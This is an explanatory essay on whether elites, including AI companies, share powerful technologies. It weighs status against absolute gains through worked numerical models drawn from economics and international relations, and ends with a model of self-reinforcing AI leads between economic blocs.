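# Whether elites share powerful technologies: status and absolute gains

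## The choice to share, and what counts as status or absolute gain

A small group that holds a powerful technology others want can keep it or share it. Sharing often makes the group richer, because people with better tools produce more, buy more, and invent things the group can use. It also makes the group less exceptional, because many other people now have what set its members apart. Whether the group shares depends partly on which of these effects its members care about more. Economists, philosophers and scholars of international relations have all studied versions of this problem. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence face the choice now, as other groups did long before them.

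### Who the elite are

*Rethinking elites* (Khan, 2014) defines elites as people with "vastly disproportionate control over, or access to, a resource", and adds that they must be able to turn that resource into others, as the rich turn money into influence. This definition covers owners as well as officials who control a resource through their post without owning it. It is a little too broad for the question of sharing, because many people have a great deal of a resource but no say over who else gets it. From here on, "elite" means a small group that can decide whether others get a technology or a share of the wealth it creates. Under this definition, a salaried director who votes on what a company releases is part of the elite, but a passive investor with a large stake in the company may not be.

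### Access, wealth and control

"Sharing" a technology can mean letting other people use it (access), giving them part of the income from it (wealth), or giving them a say in what happens to it (control). Lawyers divide ownership in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes the owner's position as a bundle of rights that may vary from case to case. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré's list of what full ownership contains, set out in lecture notes from the Ames Foundation, has separate entries for the right to use a thing, the right to decide who else may use it and how, and the right to the income.

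Suppose a farmer owns a field between a neighbor's house and the road, and grants the neighbor a right of way. The farmer still sells the whole harvest and chooses what to plant, so the neighbor has gained access to the field without taking any of the farmer's wealth or control.

It also matters how easily the farmer can withdraw access. A dinner guest has access to the host's house, but the host can end the visit. A right of way is more lasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it binds whoever acquires the field next. An elite that can withdraw access at will has kept more control than one that cannot.

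Other combinations are possible. A city that forbids the owner of a historic building to demolish it gains some control over the building, but no right to use it or collect the rent. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) imagine a risky drug-discovery system that only a designated user may run, while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them. Outsiders would get much of the benefit without any access to the system. They distinguish four things that AI companies mean by "democratising" AI: spreading its use, its development, its profits and its governance. Use and development are forms of access, while profits and governance correspond to wealth and control. They also point out that these can conflict; for example, a public that gains control may vote to restrict access.

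### Absolute gains, relative gains and status

An absolute gain is an improvement in what a person has, whatever others have, while a relative gain is an improvement in what they have compared with others. Both terms describe what people have rather than what they want.

Status is the value a person puts on standing above others, and two people in identical positions may value that standing very differently. Formal models represent this difference with a status weight, *s*, which measures how much relative standing counts in a person's payoff.

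The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in the Taipei Times in 2024, asked why anyone with $500 million would long for a billion, when the extra money could buy so little. He answered that "billionaire" is a rank. He also argued that high standing makes a person more persuasive, so someone may seek it for the influence it brings. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019), in *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status*, separate a hardwired concern for status from an instrumental one, in which status is a means to something else. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, but in principle one could test whether the person would still want to be ahead if being ahead brought nothing further.

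People compare themselves with only some others, who make up their reference group. In the large European survey used in Clark's *Who compares to whom?*, three-quarters of respondents considered income comparisons at least somewhat important. Respondents most often named colleagues as the people they compared themselves with, and the rich compared less than others did. If elites who own a technology compare themselves mainly with one another, the general public's fortunes may hardly affect their sense of standing.

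A positional good is one whose value to its owner falls as more people have it. Cass (2023) discusses education in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*. A bachelor's degree helps its holder more in the job market when fewer rivals have one, but the pleasure of learning the subject doesn't depend on how many others learn it. So a good can be positional in one use and not in another. The same distinction applies to technologies. Software that drafts letters is about as useful when the neighbors have it too, but a method for getting to bargains before other traders loses most of its value once they learn it.

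Status and absolute gains are hard to separate in positional goods. Harry Brighouse (2004), describing a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, writes in *More on Positional Goods* that these goods fuse concerns with absolutes and relativities. A trader who gives away their method loses money, which is an absolute loss, so an elite may guard a lead without caring about status.

Cass also distinguishes benefits that happen to depend on relative position from those that consist in it. Job prospects depend on relative education, but this could change if employers hired differently or the economy produced more good jobs. Coming first in a race consists in being ahead of everyone else, so growth cannot create more first places. This distinction bears on whether an elite could be compensated for sharing. An owner who fears losing customers might accept a payment or a bigger market instead, but neither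 would replace being first for an owner who prizes it.

### A worked example

Suppose one member of an elite has 100 units of wealth, or of anything else people can add up, and each outsider has 10. If the elite shares its technology, the member will have 150 and each outsider will have 60.

| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Elite member's holding | 100 | 150 |
| Everyone else's holding | 10 | 60 |
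| Member's rank | above everyone else | above everyone else |
| Gap | 90 | 90 |
| Ratio | 10 | 2.5 |

The member gains 50 in absolute terms. Whether the member also loses status depends on how we measure it. The member's rank and gap over others are unchanged, but the ratio falls from ten times what others have to two and a half times. To keep the old ratio while everyone else rises to 60, the member would need to end up with 600.

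Economists use each of these measures. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024), a theoretical study of how a monopolist would sell such goods, defines *rank* exactly: a buyer's status equals the share of people who have less, plus half the share who have the same. If the elite in the example is one person in every hundred, and holdings are equal within each group, each member scores 0.995 and each outsider 0.495, both before and after sharing. If sharing instead brought everyone to 150, everyone would score 0.5. Each member would lose 0.495, almost half the scale, and each outsider would gain 0.005.

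*Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) includes a simple version of the *gap* measure as a special case of a more general model. When a person enjoys being above others exactly as much as they dislike being below, their status is proportional to their own consumption minus the average. If we replace consumption with holdings, the gap in the example doesn't change, because everyone's holdings rise by 50 and so does the average. The *ratio* measure divides by the average instead of subtracting it. On that measure, nearly any broad sharing lowers an elite's status, because outsiders start with so little that a modest amount multiplies what they have.

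Economists call status ordinal if only rank matters and cardinal if the distances between people matter as well. The choice of definition changes conclusions. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2008), in *Ordinal vs cardinal status*, took two well-known theoretical results, one built on each definition, and showed that neither holds under the other.

How relative position is measured can also reverse the decision to share. In *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, Tyssedal (2024) assumes that people always prefer a higher relative position and consider absolute gains only when relative position is the same. Tyssedal admits that this is a strong assumption, made for simplicity. If the elite member has this preference and relative position means rank or gap, sharing leaves relative position unchanged, so the member shares to gain the extra 50. If it means ratio, the member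 refuses, and would still refuse if the offer were 500 instead of 150.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people judge their status by the size of the gap between themselves and others, rather than by rank. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026) let participants spend their earnings on digital decals whose only use was to be seen by others in their group. If participants cared about rank, they should have spent just enough to pass a rival, but they rarely did. In the best-fitting model, people compare themselves with each peer, and an extra unit of gap matters less the larger the gap already is. If elites feel the same way, someone who is 90 ahead could give up a fair amount of that lead and barely notice.

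That assumption is very uncertain, because decals are very different from a technology that changes who is rich. Also, none of the seven models that Freer and colleagues compared uses a ratio, so they did not test the only measure on which the elite member in the example loses.

The choice of reference group can matter as much as the choice of measure. If the member compares themselves only with fellow members, who also go from 100 to 150, then rank, gap and ratio all stay the same and the member loses no status by sharing. Sharing can lower the member's status if they compare themselves with people outside the group, or if one member shares and another finds a way to profit from it.

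*Why Humans Care More About Rank Than Riches* (Omary, 2026), an opinion piece, observes that people can create wealth, but one person's rise in rank pushes somebody else down. On all three measures, the average standing across a whole population is fixed: the rank score above always averages one half, the difference from the average zero, and the ratio to the average one. Sharing can therefore raise everybody's absolute holding, as it does in the example, but it can only redistribute relative standing. Narrowing the gaps could still leave people more content on the whole if being behind hurts more than being ahead pleases.

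### Four reasons to withhold

An elite that refuses to share may not be thinking about status at all.

A member who withholds a technology for status wants to stay ahead, and would refuse to share it even if sharing cost no money, endangered nobody and left the elite's power intact. In the example, this member turns down the extra 50 because the ratio would drop to 2.5.

A more ordinary motive is income. The elite earns rent, meaning income above what competition would allow, by keeping others out, and it wants to protect that rent. Waldron and Penner (2026) remark in *Notes to Property and Ownership* that someone who profits from a product is using a right to exclude those who will not pay.

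An elite withholds a technology to protect its power when it fears that people could use the technology to resist, replace or coerce the elite. The Open University describes a parallel in the "realist" view of international relations, where states may forgo large absolute gains because they must look after their own security.

The last motive is safety. The elite expects that some people with access would use the technology to do serious harm. Seger and colleagues compare such restrictions with legal limits on certain medicines and treaty limits on nuclear weapons.

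These motives can look the same from the outside. Suppose a firm rents out its machine by the hour but refuses to publish the design, saying that the design is dangerous. The firm might be worried about misuse or protecting its rent, or its founders might fear a challenger or simply like being the only people who can build the machine. The firm's explanation does little to show which motive it has, because safety is the most respectable of the four reasons and anyone can offer it. The founders may also have several of these motives at once, and may not know themselves which one explains their decision. To tell the motives apart, an observer needs a change in circumstances that affects only one of them. For example, if a payment fully replaced the lost rent, a firm that cared only about income would have no reason left to refuse.

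## Models in which elites value being ahead

In the worked example, sharing raises the elite member's holding from 100 to 150 but cuts the ratio to outsiders' holdings from 10 to 2.5. Whether the member accepts depends on how much the ratio matters to them, and a short formula makes this exact. Let *x* be what the member holds and *y* what each outsider holds, and let the member's payoff be

(1 − *s*) ln *x* + *s* ln(*x*/*y*)

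The first part is the value of having more, and the second is the value of having more than others. The natural logarithm, ln, makes equal percentage gains count equally, so going from 100 to 150 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 1,500. The status weight *s* runs from 0, for someone who cares only about their own holding, to 1, for someone who cares only about the ratio.

Because ln(*x*/*y*) equals ln *x* − ln *y*, the payoff simplifies to ln *x* − *s* ln *y*. The member's own holding counts in full whatever *s* is, and outsiders' holdings count against it in proportion to *s*. If sharing changes the two holdings to *x*′ and *y*′, the member shares only if

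ln(*x*′/*x*) > *s* ln(*y*′/*y*)

In the example, the member's holding grows by a factor of 1.5 and each outsider's by a factor of 6. The logarithms of these factors are about 0.41 and 1.79, so the member shares only if *s* is below about 0.23. A member at that threshold would accept a doubling of everyone else's holdings if their own rose by at least 17%.

The formula was devised for this example, and 0.23 is not an estimate of how real elites behave. It does show that the decision depends on how the member's percentage gain compares with that of outsiders. If sharing raises everyone's holdings by the same percentage, any member with *s* below 1 agrees. If outsiders gain proportionally more, the member needs a larger gain to agree. At *s* = 0.5, the member would need to end up with 245 instead of 150.

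The formula also implies that a member who thinks in ratios is most reluctant to help the people who need it most. Suppose sharing always adds 50 to each outsider's holding. If outsiders start with 50, their holdings double and the threshold is 0.58. If they start with 1, their holdings grow 51-fold and the threshold falls to 0.10, even though they end up with only 51 instead of 100. It's hard to believe that many owners would feel more threatened by the poorer group, which is a reason to doubt that a pure ratio describes how people feel about their lead.

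### Gap and rank

We can replace the second part of the payoff with a different measure of status and keep the first. Status could be the gap, *x* − *y*, divided by its original value of 90, or the rank score from the previous section, with the elite again making up one person in a hundred. Sharing in the example changes neither measure, so the member's payoff rises by (1 − *s*) × 0.41. This is positive for every *s* below 1, so even a member who cares a great deal about status shares.

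Other outcomes are less favorable for the member. The table gives the highest status weight at which the member still shares, given starting values of 100 and 10. "Any" means the member shares at any weight below 1.

| Holdings after sharing (member / each outsider) | Ratio | Gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 15 | any | any | any |
| 150 / 60 | 0.23 | any | any |
| 150 / 80 | 0.19 | 0.65 | any |
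| 150 / 150 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 150 / 200 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The numbers can't be compared across columns, because a unit of rank isn't equivalent to a unit of gap. But the point where "any" changes to a number in each column shows when sharing starts to lower the member's status. On the ratio measure, this happens as soon as outsiders gain a larger percentage than the member, and on the gap measure, as soon as they gain more units. On the rank measure, it happens only when outsiders draw level with the member.

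### When outsiders can overtake

An elite that cares about rank has to consider what outsiders could later do with a technology it shares. Cheap heating makes outsiders more comfortable without changing who leads, but a method of producing whatever the elite is rich in could make them comfortable at first and later put them ahead.

The risk of being overtaken can deter a member from sharing even when it is not large. Suppose the member will hold 150 after sharing, but there is some chance that all the outsiders will end up with more. If that happened, the member's rank score would fall from 0.995 to 0.005. The member shares only if the chance of this is below about 41% at *s* = 0.5, or below about 10% at *s* = 0.8.

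If only some outsiders pass the member, the rank score falls by roughly their share of the population. It falls by only about 0.1 if one outsider in ten overtakes the member, and hardly at all if a few newcomers reach the very top. That seems wrong for people who take pride in being among the first few and who compare themselves with a few dozen rivals rather than the whole population.

An elite worried about rank can share without helping anyone overtake it, either by giving away what the technology produces or by allowing access that it can later withdraw. Outsiders' holdings rise in either case, but the elite keeps control of the technology. This would not satisfy a member who cares about the ratio of their own holdings to outsiders', because that ratio falls whenever outsiders gain proportionally more, whatever the source of the gain.

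### Goods that growth cannot multiply

People with no interest in status may still need to stay ahead of others to get things whose supply does not grow with demand, such as attractive jobs, urban property and land for leisure. The economist Fred Hirsch made this argument in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). As Tyssedal summarizes it, demand for these things rises as populations and their wants grow, and who gets them depends on relative position, usually in income, wealth or education.

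Suppose everybody spends a fraction *s* of their wealth on land, which is in fixed supply, and the rest on things that producers can make more of. The price of land rises in proportion to total spending on it, so each person's share of the land equals their share of total wealth. If the elite is a small part of the population, average wealth is close to what each outsider has, so the amount of land a member gets is proportional to *x*/*y*. With logarithmic payoffs, this gives the same sharing condition as before, except that *s* is now the share of a budget spent on scarce goods. In the example, a member who spends more than about 23% of their wealth on such goods loses by sharing, even if they don't care about being ahead.

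Someone who sees this person refuse could easily mistake them for a status seeker, but a guaranteed piece of land would remove this person's objection and not a status seeker's. Hirsch's argument also applies only where outsiders bid for the same things as elites. Outsiders who rise from 10 to 60 may push up the price of ordinary city apartments long before they compete for an estate by the sea.

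### Keeping the right company

Some scarce goods, such as friends, spouses and invitations, are not for sale. Corneo and Grüner (1996) argue in *Social Limits to Redistribution* that competition for these goods can limit redistribution in a democracy. Middle-class voters may support low taxes simply to keep the poor from competing with them for friends and spouses.

*Social limits to redistribution and conspicuous norms* (Ferrari 2018) describes and extends the original model. People pair up, and everyone would like a partner from the top of the wealth distribution. They can't observe wealth, so they infer it from how others spend. When wealth is very unequal, spending is a good indicator of wealth, and people end up with partners of their own class. Redistribution makes spending a less reliable indicator, so the classes mix more.

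Suppose, for illustration, that a poor partner is worth 0, a middle-class partner 3 and a rich partner 4, and that the three classes are the same size. When signals of class are clear, a middle-class person gets a partner worth 3. If redistribution erases the differences and people pair at random, the average partner is worth 2.33. The middle class then has a social reason to oppose a policy that would give it money. This holds only when a middle-class partner's value is closer to a rich partner's than to a poor partner's. If the three values are 0, 1 and 5, a random partner is worth 2 on average, and the middle class gains by mixing. The rich lose by mixing in both cases.

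Ferrari also found that the outcome depends on custom, because several norms about how each class displays its wealth can persist in the same economy. Under some norms a majority votes for full redistribution, while under others the middle class accepts very little redistribution in return for mixing with the rich and keeping the poor out. The distribution of wealth therefore isn't enough to predict how people will vote.

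In these models, inequality is useful to elites because it shows who has high status. An elite with another reliable marker of status could share more wealth without losing its social advantages. Laws about who may wear what are one such marker, and *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) models them as a ruling elite's response to ordinary people's spending. Corneo and Grüner's result also suggests that an elite that refuses to share will have allies among the people just below it, who may lose more socially from the rise of the poor than they would gain in money.

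### The cost of keeping a rank

The table above treats rank as something the elite already has, but people often have to pay to show it. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model this as a contest in which people care about what they consume and about their rank in the consumption of one visible good. Each person decides how much to spend on that good, knowing that the others are deciding too, and everyone spends more than is efficient.

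Hopkins and Kornienko then find that in a richer society almost everybody spends more on display, and utility is lower at each income level. An income of 60 gives less satisfaction in a society where many others have 60 than in one where few do. A person whose income rises from 10 to 60 as the society grows richer may still gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002) also found that people on lower incomes spend more on display and are worse off in a more equal society than people with the same income in a less equal one.

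Hopkins and Kornienko's *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* compares people at the same rank under different income distributions. In its model, raising the lowest incomes makes the poorest better off but also intensifies competition for status, so people in the middle can end up worse off even if their own incomes have risen.

Hopkins points out that in rank models each person's spending depends only on the incomes between the poorest person's and their own. Any rise in incomes below an elite therefore puts pressure on it, while a change in the top incomes doesn't affect anyone poorer.

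A two-class version shows how much an elite may have to spend on display. Suppose each outsider would give up half their holding to pass for a member of the elite. While outsiders have 10, a member has to spend 5 on display to deter imitators, which leaves 95 for everything else. After the sharing in the example, outsiders have 60, so the member has to spend 30 and has 120 left. The member still gains, but half of the extra 50 goes to display. If sharing had brought outsiders to 120, the member would have to spend 60 and would have only 90 left. That member would still be richer than every outsider, but would have been better off refusing to share. Sharing can therefore hurt an elite that has to display its rank well before any outsider catches up.

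These results change if people care about the size of the gaps between them. When people mostly look upward and mind how far ahead others are, Hopkins finds that greater *inequality* can increase display by many people and reduce welfare at all income levels. Sharing could then reduce the competition. If people also enjoy being ahead of those below them, everyone spends too much, and a planner who restrained display could make everybody better off, including the rich. If they dislike being ahead, restraint can leave the rich worse off. Hopkins compares the rich in this case to a factory that pollutes a river but suffers none of the damage.

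### Status earned by giving

In the models so far, status is only a reason to withhold technology. But rich people give away large sums, often with their names attached. In the standard economic model of giving, people care about their own consumption and the total contributed to a public good. Glazer and Konrad (1996), in *A Signaling Explanation for Charity*, note that this model wrongly predicts that in large societies only the very rich give and total giving is a negligible share of income.

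Their alternative is that people often give to show that they are rich. A large gift is convincing because a poorer person couldn't afford it. This would explain why few donors choose to be anonymous. It also fits a pattern that Harbaugh (1998) found in gifts by alumni of a prestigious law school. When an organization publishes its donors' names in categories by size of gift, most donors give exactly the minimum for their category. Someone who cared only about the cause would have no reason to stop there. The pattern suggests that status can increase giving, but also that donors give only as much as recognition requires.

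Gifts can also show generosity. Bracha and Vesterlund, in *How Low Can You Go?*, point out that a person may prefer looking poor and generous to looking rich and stingy. If a gift reveals a large fortune, people may ask why the gift wasn't larger. In their experiment, reputations for wealth and for generosity both affected behavior, so making gifts public does not always increase them.

We can add the status from giving to the sharing condition. If *g* is what the admiration is worth to the member, then the member shares if

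ln(*x*′/*x*) + *g* > *s* ln(*y*′/*y*)

In the example, a member with *s* = 0.5 refuses to share when *g* is zero and agrees only when *g* exceeds 0.49. A *g* of 0.49 is worth as much to them as raising their own holding from 150 to 245. That is a lot of admiration, though perhaps not an implausible amount for someone who already has everything they want to buy.

The desire for status can discourage or encourage sharing, depending on what a person's standing rests on. If it rests on having what others lack, they lose it by sharing. The purest case is a taste for owning what others want and cannot have, which Imas and Madarász (2022) model in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. Sharing adds to a person's standing when it rests on being seen to provide, as long as people know who provided and think well of them for it.

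An elite's willingness to share also depends on what it shares. A donor who pays for a hospital wing is widely admired and hardly changes anyone's relative wealth, so *g* is large and the right-hand side is close to zero. Sharing a productive technology can multiply what outsiders have. It may also earn less admiration, because an elite that gets richer by sharing gives nothing up and so shows neither wealth nor generosity. A status-seeking elite should therefore prefer making visible gifts of wealth to giving wide access to the technology that produced it, and should be most reluctant to share control.

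The richest person may also not value being ahead. In Hopkins's model, people put one weight on the distance to those above them and another on the distance to those below. The richest person has nobody above, so only the second weight counts. If they enjoy the distance, they have a reason to keep it, but if it makes them uncomfortable, they would give up some wealth to narrow it. If they compare themselves only with people above them, the wealth of people below doesn't affect their status. Hopkins cites a study of household spending by Drechsel-Grau and Schmid that found only upward comparisons. If elites are like those households, status would give the richest little reason to withhold technology until someone threatened to pass them.

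### How well the assumptions hold

In the sharing condition, *s* is a fixed number. Gradstein and Ventura (2026), in *Social Status, Inequality, and Redistribution*, let the importance of status grow with inequality. Their status term is a person's income divided by the average, as in the ratio measure, multiplied by a factor for how salient status is. Voters choose a tax rate in each generation. Low taxes widen inequality and make status more salient, which can lower support for taxes further. Of two societies with the same preferences, one could then settle into high taxes and little inequality, and the other into low taxes and high inequality. If this is right, an early decision to withhold a technology could make later sharing harder, because it would make people care more about rank.

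The salience factor multiplies status inside a logarithm, so an increase in salience adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, even for people far below the average. The result is less convincing because the lock-in depends on this. It seems strange that the poor would enjoy living in a society where status matters more.

Gradstein and Ventura also present survey evidence, which suggests that people put different weights on status but is not evidence that inequality raises those weights. In about 375,000 responses to the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2022, people who said that being rich was important to them supported redistribution less, even after allowing for income. The difference was small. Each step up a six-point scale of wanting to be rich went with a drop of less than a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale of support.

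The weight people place on status may also rise with wealth. Keren (2025), in *Homo Economicus is also a social animal; ergo, he can be taxed*, argues that the desire for standing grows as incomes move beyond subsistence, which would matter most for very large fortunes. Keren concludes that if people want rank, a tax that leaves everyone's rank unchanged won't discourage them from working. Similarly, members of an elite who care about their rank within it could all give up wealth together without losing status.

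Another assumption is that the elite acts as one. A member who shares alone may fall behind the rest. Tyssedal uses a game called the Stag Hunt to show how much harm this can do. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and get 10 each. Either can instead catch a hare alone and get 4, but someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunters who care only about food will cooperate if they trust each other. If they put relative position first, each prefers to take the hare while the other hunts stag, because each would rather be ahead 4 to 0 than level at 10 each. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each hunter does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Tyssedal thinks repeated dealings can undo some of this harm, since pairs who keep cooperating pull ahead of pairs who don't. Still, an elite might fail to share even if all its members would gain from sharing together.

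The condition also assumes that members compare themselves with outsiders. Its status term drops out if they compare themselves only with one another and all gain equally. In a more realistic case between these two, the rich compete with a middle class that also competes with the poor. Sanesi, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Segregation, poverty stigma, and redistribution in a status signaling model*, show that the rich then gain in some circumstances when the poor get richer.

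For example, suppose the poor have 10, the middle class 40 and the rich 100, and that people would give up half of what they have left to pass for the class above. The middle class has to spend 5 to stay distinct from the poor, which leaves it 35. It would give up half of that to pass for rich, so the rich have to spend 17.5 to stay distinct. If the poor now rise to 20, the middle class has to spend 10, which leaves it 30, and the rich need to spend only 15. Each rich person saves 2.5 because the middle class, after spending more to stay distinct from the poor, has less left to spend on passing for rich.

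This saving is rarely large enough to justify the rich paying for the increase themselves. With these numbers, they would break even only if they outnumbered the poor by four to one. Sanesi and colleagues prove that, in general, the rich must outnumber the poor to break even, so a small elite could not. It might still support a tax on both the rich and the middle class, which would leave the middle class paying the tax and also spending more on display. If looking rich is valuable enough, raising poor incomes hurts the rich instead, because the middle class becomes more tempted to stop trying to look different from the poor and put everything into imitating the rich.

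Sanesi and colleagues find that in either case the rich gain when poverty carries more stigma, because the middle class is then less willing to risk looking poor. They suggest this may be why some better-off voters support benefits that shame their recipients.

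## Models of several rival elites

The sharing condition in the previous section describes one elite facing people who hold much less. Many elites also have rivals of about their own size, such as other governments or, for an AI developer, other AI companies. A deal with one rival can leave an elite behind its partner but ahead of everyone else. Scholars of international relations worked out much of the theory for this case around 1990, with states instead of elites.

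### Two rivals

No authority above states can enforce their agreements, but liberal scholars argued in the 1980s that states could still cooperate if they dealt with each other repeatedly. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, illustrates the argument with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who always cheat each lose 15 over three rounds, while two who always cooperate each lose only 3. The post adds that liberals cannot use such a simple game to dismiss worries about relative gains. Players who cooperate in it lose the same amount, so neither falls behind the other.

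Joseph Grieco pressed that worry in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that a state's main aim in any relationship is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", because its security depends on relative capabilities. It will therefore turn down a deal that makes it much richer if it expects its partner to gain more, because it fears for its relative power rather than because it wants status.

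Grieco also proposed a formula in which a state values a deal at its own gain minus a coefficient times the gap between its partner's gain and its own. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula doesn't match Grieco's claim. Suppose a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. Grieco's claim implies that the state refuses. But if its coefficient is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout treated this as a defect in the formula. It seems better to keep the formula and soften the claim, because it would be very odd for a state to give up any gain, however large, to avoid falling slightly behind.

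### More than two rivals

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains makes cooperation between two states harder, but found that it matters much less when more states are involved.

For example, suppose a deal gives A 3 units and B 5, and A values it at its own gain minus *k* times its rivals' average gain. If B is A's only rival, the deal is worth 3 − 5*k* to A, which accepts only if *k* is below 0.6. Now suppose A has five rivals, and the four outside the deal gain nothing. The average gain across all five is 1, so A accepts if *k* is below 3. B still gains more than A, but A gains relative to the other four.

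A threshold of 3 is very high. At *k* = 1, A cares only about the gap between itself and the average rival. Above 1, A would feel worse off if everybody gained the same amount. Few people are that spiteful, and Grieco's formula, rewritten in this form, never produces a *k* as high as 1. With just two rivals, one of them outside the deal, the threshold is 1.2. With these numbers, adding one outsider is enough to make any A with a plausible *k* accept.

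Refusing is even less attractive if B can find another partner. If A turns B down and B makes the same deal with C, A gains nothing and its five rivals gain 1.6 on average, so A's payoff is −1.6*k*. Accepting would give A 3 − *k*, which is better whatever *k* is. Refusing to share a technology with a rival therefore protects an elite's lead only if nobody else will supply the technology. Lieshout similarly objected that Grieco compared the partners' gains with each other but neglected what would happen without a deal. A state may hate how much an ally gains from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

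The example treats all rivals as equally important. If A worries only about B, perhaps because the others are too small to threaten it, the threshold returns to 0.6. Snidal allowed for something like this, noting that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are central. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that didn't need those assumptions.

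Mosher (2003) raised a different objection in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*. Mosher argued that states compare gains in percentages and that new states now come from the breakup of old ones. Under those assumptions, adding states often doesn't reduce concerns about relative gains.

We can see this by changing the example so that A and B start with 100 each and B then breaks up into five states with 20 each. A makes a deal with one of these states that is a fifth the size of the original deal, so A gains 0.6 and its partner gains 1. In units, the five rivals gain 0.2 on average, and A accepts if *k* is below 3, as before. In percentages, A gains 0.6% and its partner 5%, which averages 1% across the five rivals, so the threshold is 0.6 again. If the five rivals had each been as large as A, the threshold in percentages would also have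 been 3. An elite that thinks in ratios therefore cares whether its new rivals are additional competitors or fragments of an old one.

### Leads that rivals can turn into force

Grieco treated concern for relative gains as part of what states want, while Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived it from their situation. In his model, states want only absolute gains, but a relative loss today can become an absolute loss later if the other side can use its lead to attack.

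Suppose A again gains 3 and B gains 5, and B's lead of 2 would let it seize 4 units from A in a war. If fighting would use up more than 4 of B's units, B has no reason to attack, and A can safely take the deal. If fighting would use up fewer than 4, B attacks and A ends up 1 unit worse off than when it started. A has the same preferences in both cases, but it should refuse the deal in the second.

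A change in the losses from fighting would show whether A refuses the deal out of fear or for status. If A fears attack, it should accept once B would lose more than it would gain by attacking, but if A hates being behind, it should still refuse. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to care about relative gains.

### Cooperation when position comes first

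Tyssedal's Stag Hunt, described in the previous section, becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the hunters care a lot about being ahead of each other. A hunter who abandons a partner gets 6 fewer units of food but ends up 4 units ahead, so abandoning the partner is worthwhile only if the hunter values each unit of lead at more than 1.5 units of food.

Tyssedal's other results concern how rivals divide what they produce together. Suppose two hunters would do equally well alone, and each can veto a joint hunt. If both put position first, neither accepts less than half, even if one is far more skilled. The weaker hunter benefits from caring about position, because the stronger one has to offer an equal share or hunt alone.

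If one hunter would be ahead anyway, they can agree on unequal shares. When only rank matters, they can accept any division that gives both more food and keeps the same hunter ahead. When the ratio matters, they have to preserve it exactly. For example, hunters who would get 8 and 4 alone and 24 together could agree only on 16 and 8, which is twice what each would get alone.

Adding a third hunter changes the incentives again, because two can cooperate and exclude the third. The partners get 10 each and the third gets 4, which is what each would get hunting alone. The partners stay equal to each other and move ahead of the third, so their concern for position now helps them cooperate. A very skilled hunter can exploit this concern. In one of Tyssedal's cases, the skilled hunter takes 15 and gives the partner 5. The partner gains only one unit over hunting alone but also ranks above the excluded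 hunter. By the same logic, rival elites might readily share a technology with one another while keeping it from everyone else.

Tyssedal also mentions a model by Bilancini and Boncinelli (2022), which combines the Stag Hunt with a tournament. Cooperation spreads when only a few top players win a prize, because a player who hunts alone is then sure not to win one. When prizes are common, hunting alone is safe and may be enough to win one, so cooperation dies out.

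The people left behind may be able to retaliate. In Tyssedal's last case, a productive group can keep 10 units and leave 4 for a less productive but larger group, or share so that both have 7. The larger group can respond to exclusion by starting a conflict that leaves each side with 3. It would accept 4 if it cared only about its own holding, but if it puts relative position first, it prefers 3 each, and the threat of conflict can push the productive group to share. This compromise isn't stable, because the productive group is tempted to stop sharing once the danger has passed. Tyssedal suggests that a sense of fairness may help sustain such compromises.

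This threat requires much less concern for position than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. Accepting 4 leaves the larger group 6 behind, so it prefers conflict if it minds each unit of the gap more than a sixth as much as losing a unit of its own. Status-seeking could therefore lead to more sharing when the excluded group is the one that cares about status. But the threat works only if the excluded group can do damage, and Tyssedal notes that a group on top can protect itself by monopolizing the means of violence.

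### Leads that grow by themselves

In the examples so far, a lead stays the same size unless somebody acts, but a small lead may be very valuable if it grows. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the work humans do.

The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. These gaps can widen one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The follower's imitation and investment tend to narrow the gaps.

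The outcome depends heavily on whether a technology gap shrinks or grows on its own. If the gap closes at 14% a year, it halves about every five years, and a 10% lead falls to less than 1% after 20 years. If it widens at the same rate, a 10% lead becomes more than fourfold over the same period. Sytsma calls a gap that widens on its own an intelligence explosion, because it would occur if better AI helped the leader build still better AI.

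A lead can also become permanent without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if the product of the strengths of the two links between quality and use exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If each gap would close at 20% a year, for example, two links with strengths above 0.2 are enough. Sytsma says a bloc has a decisive economic advantage when either kind of feedback keeps widening its lead and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

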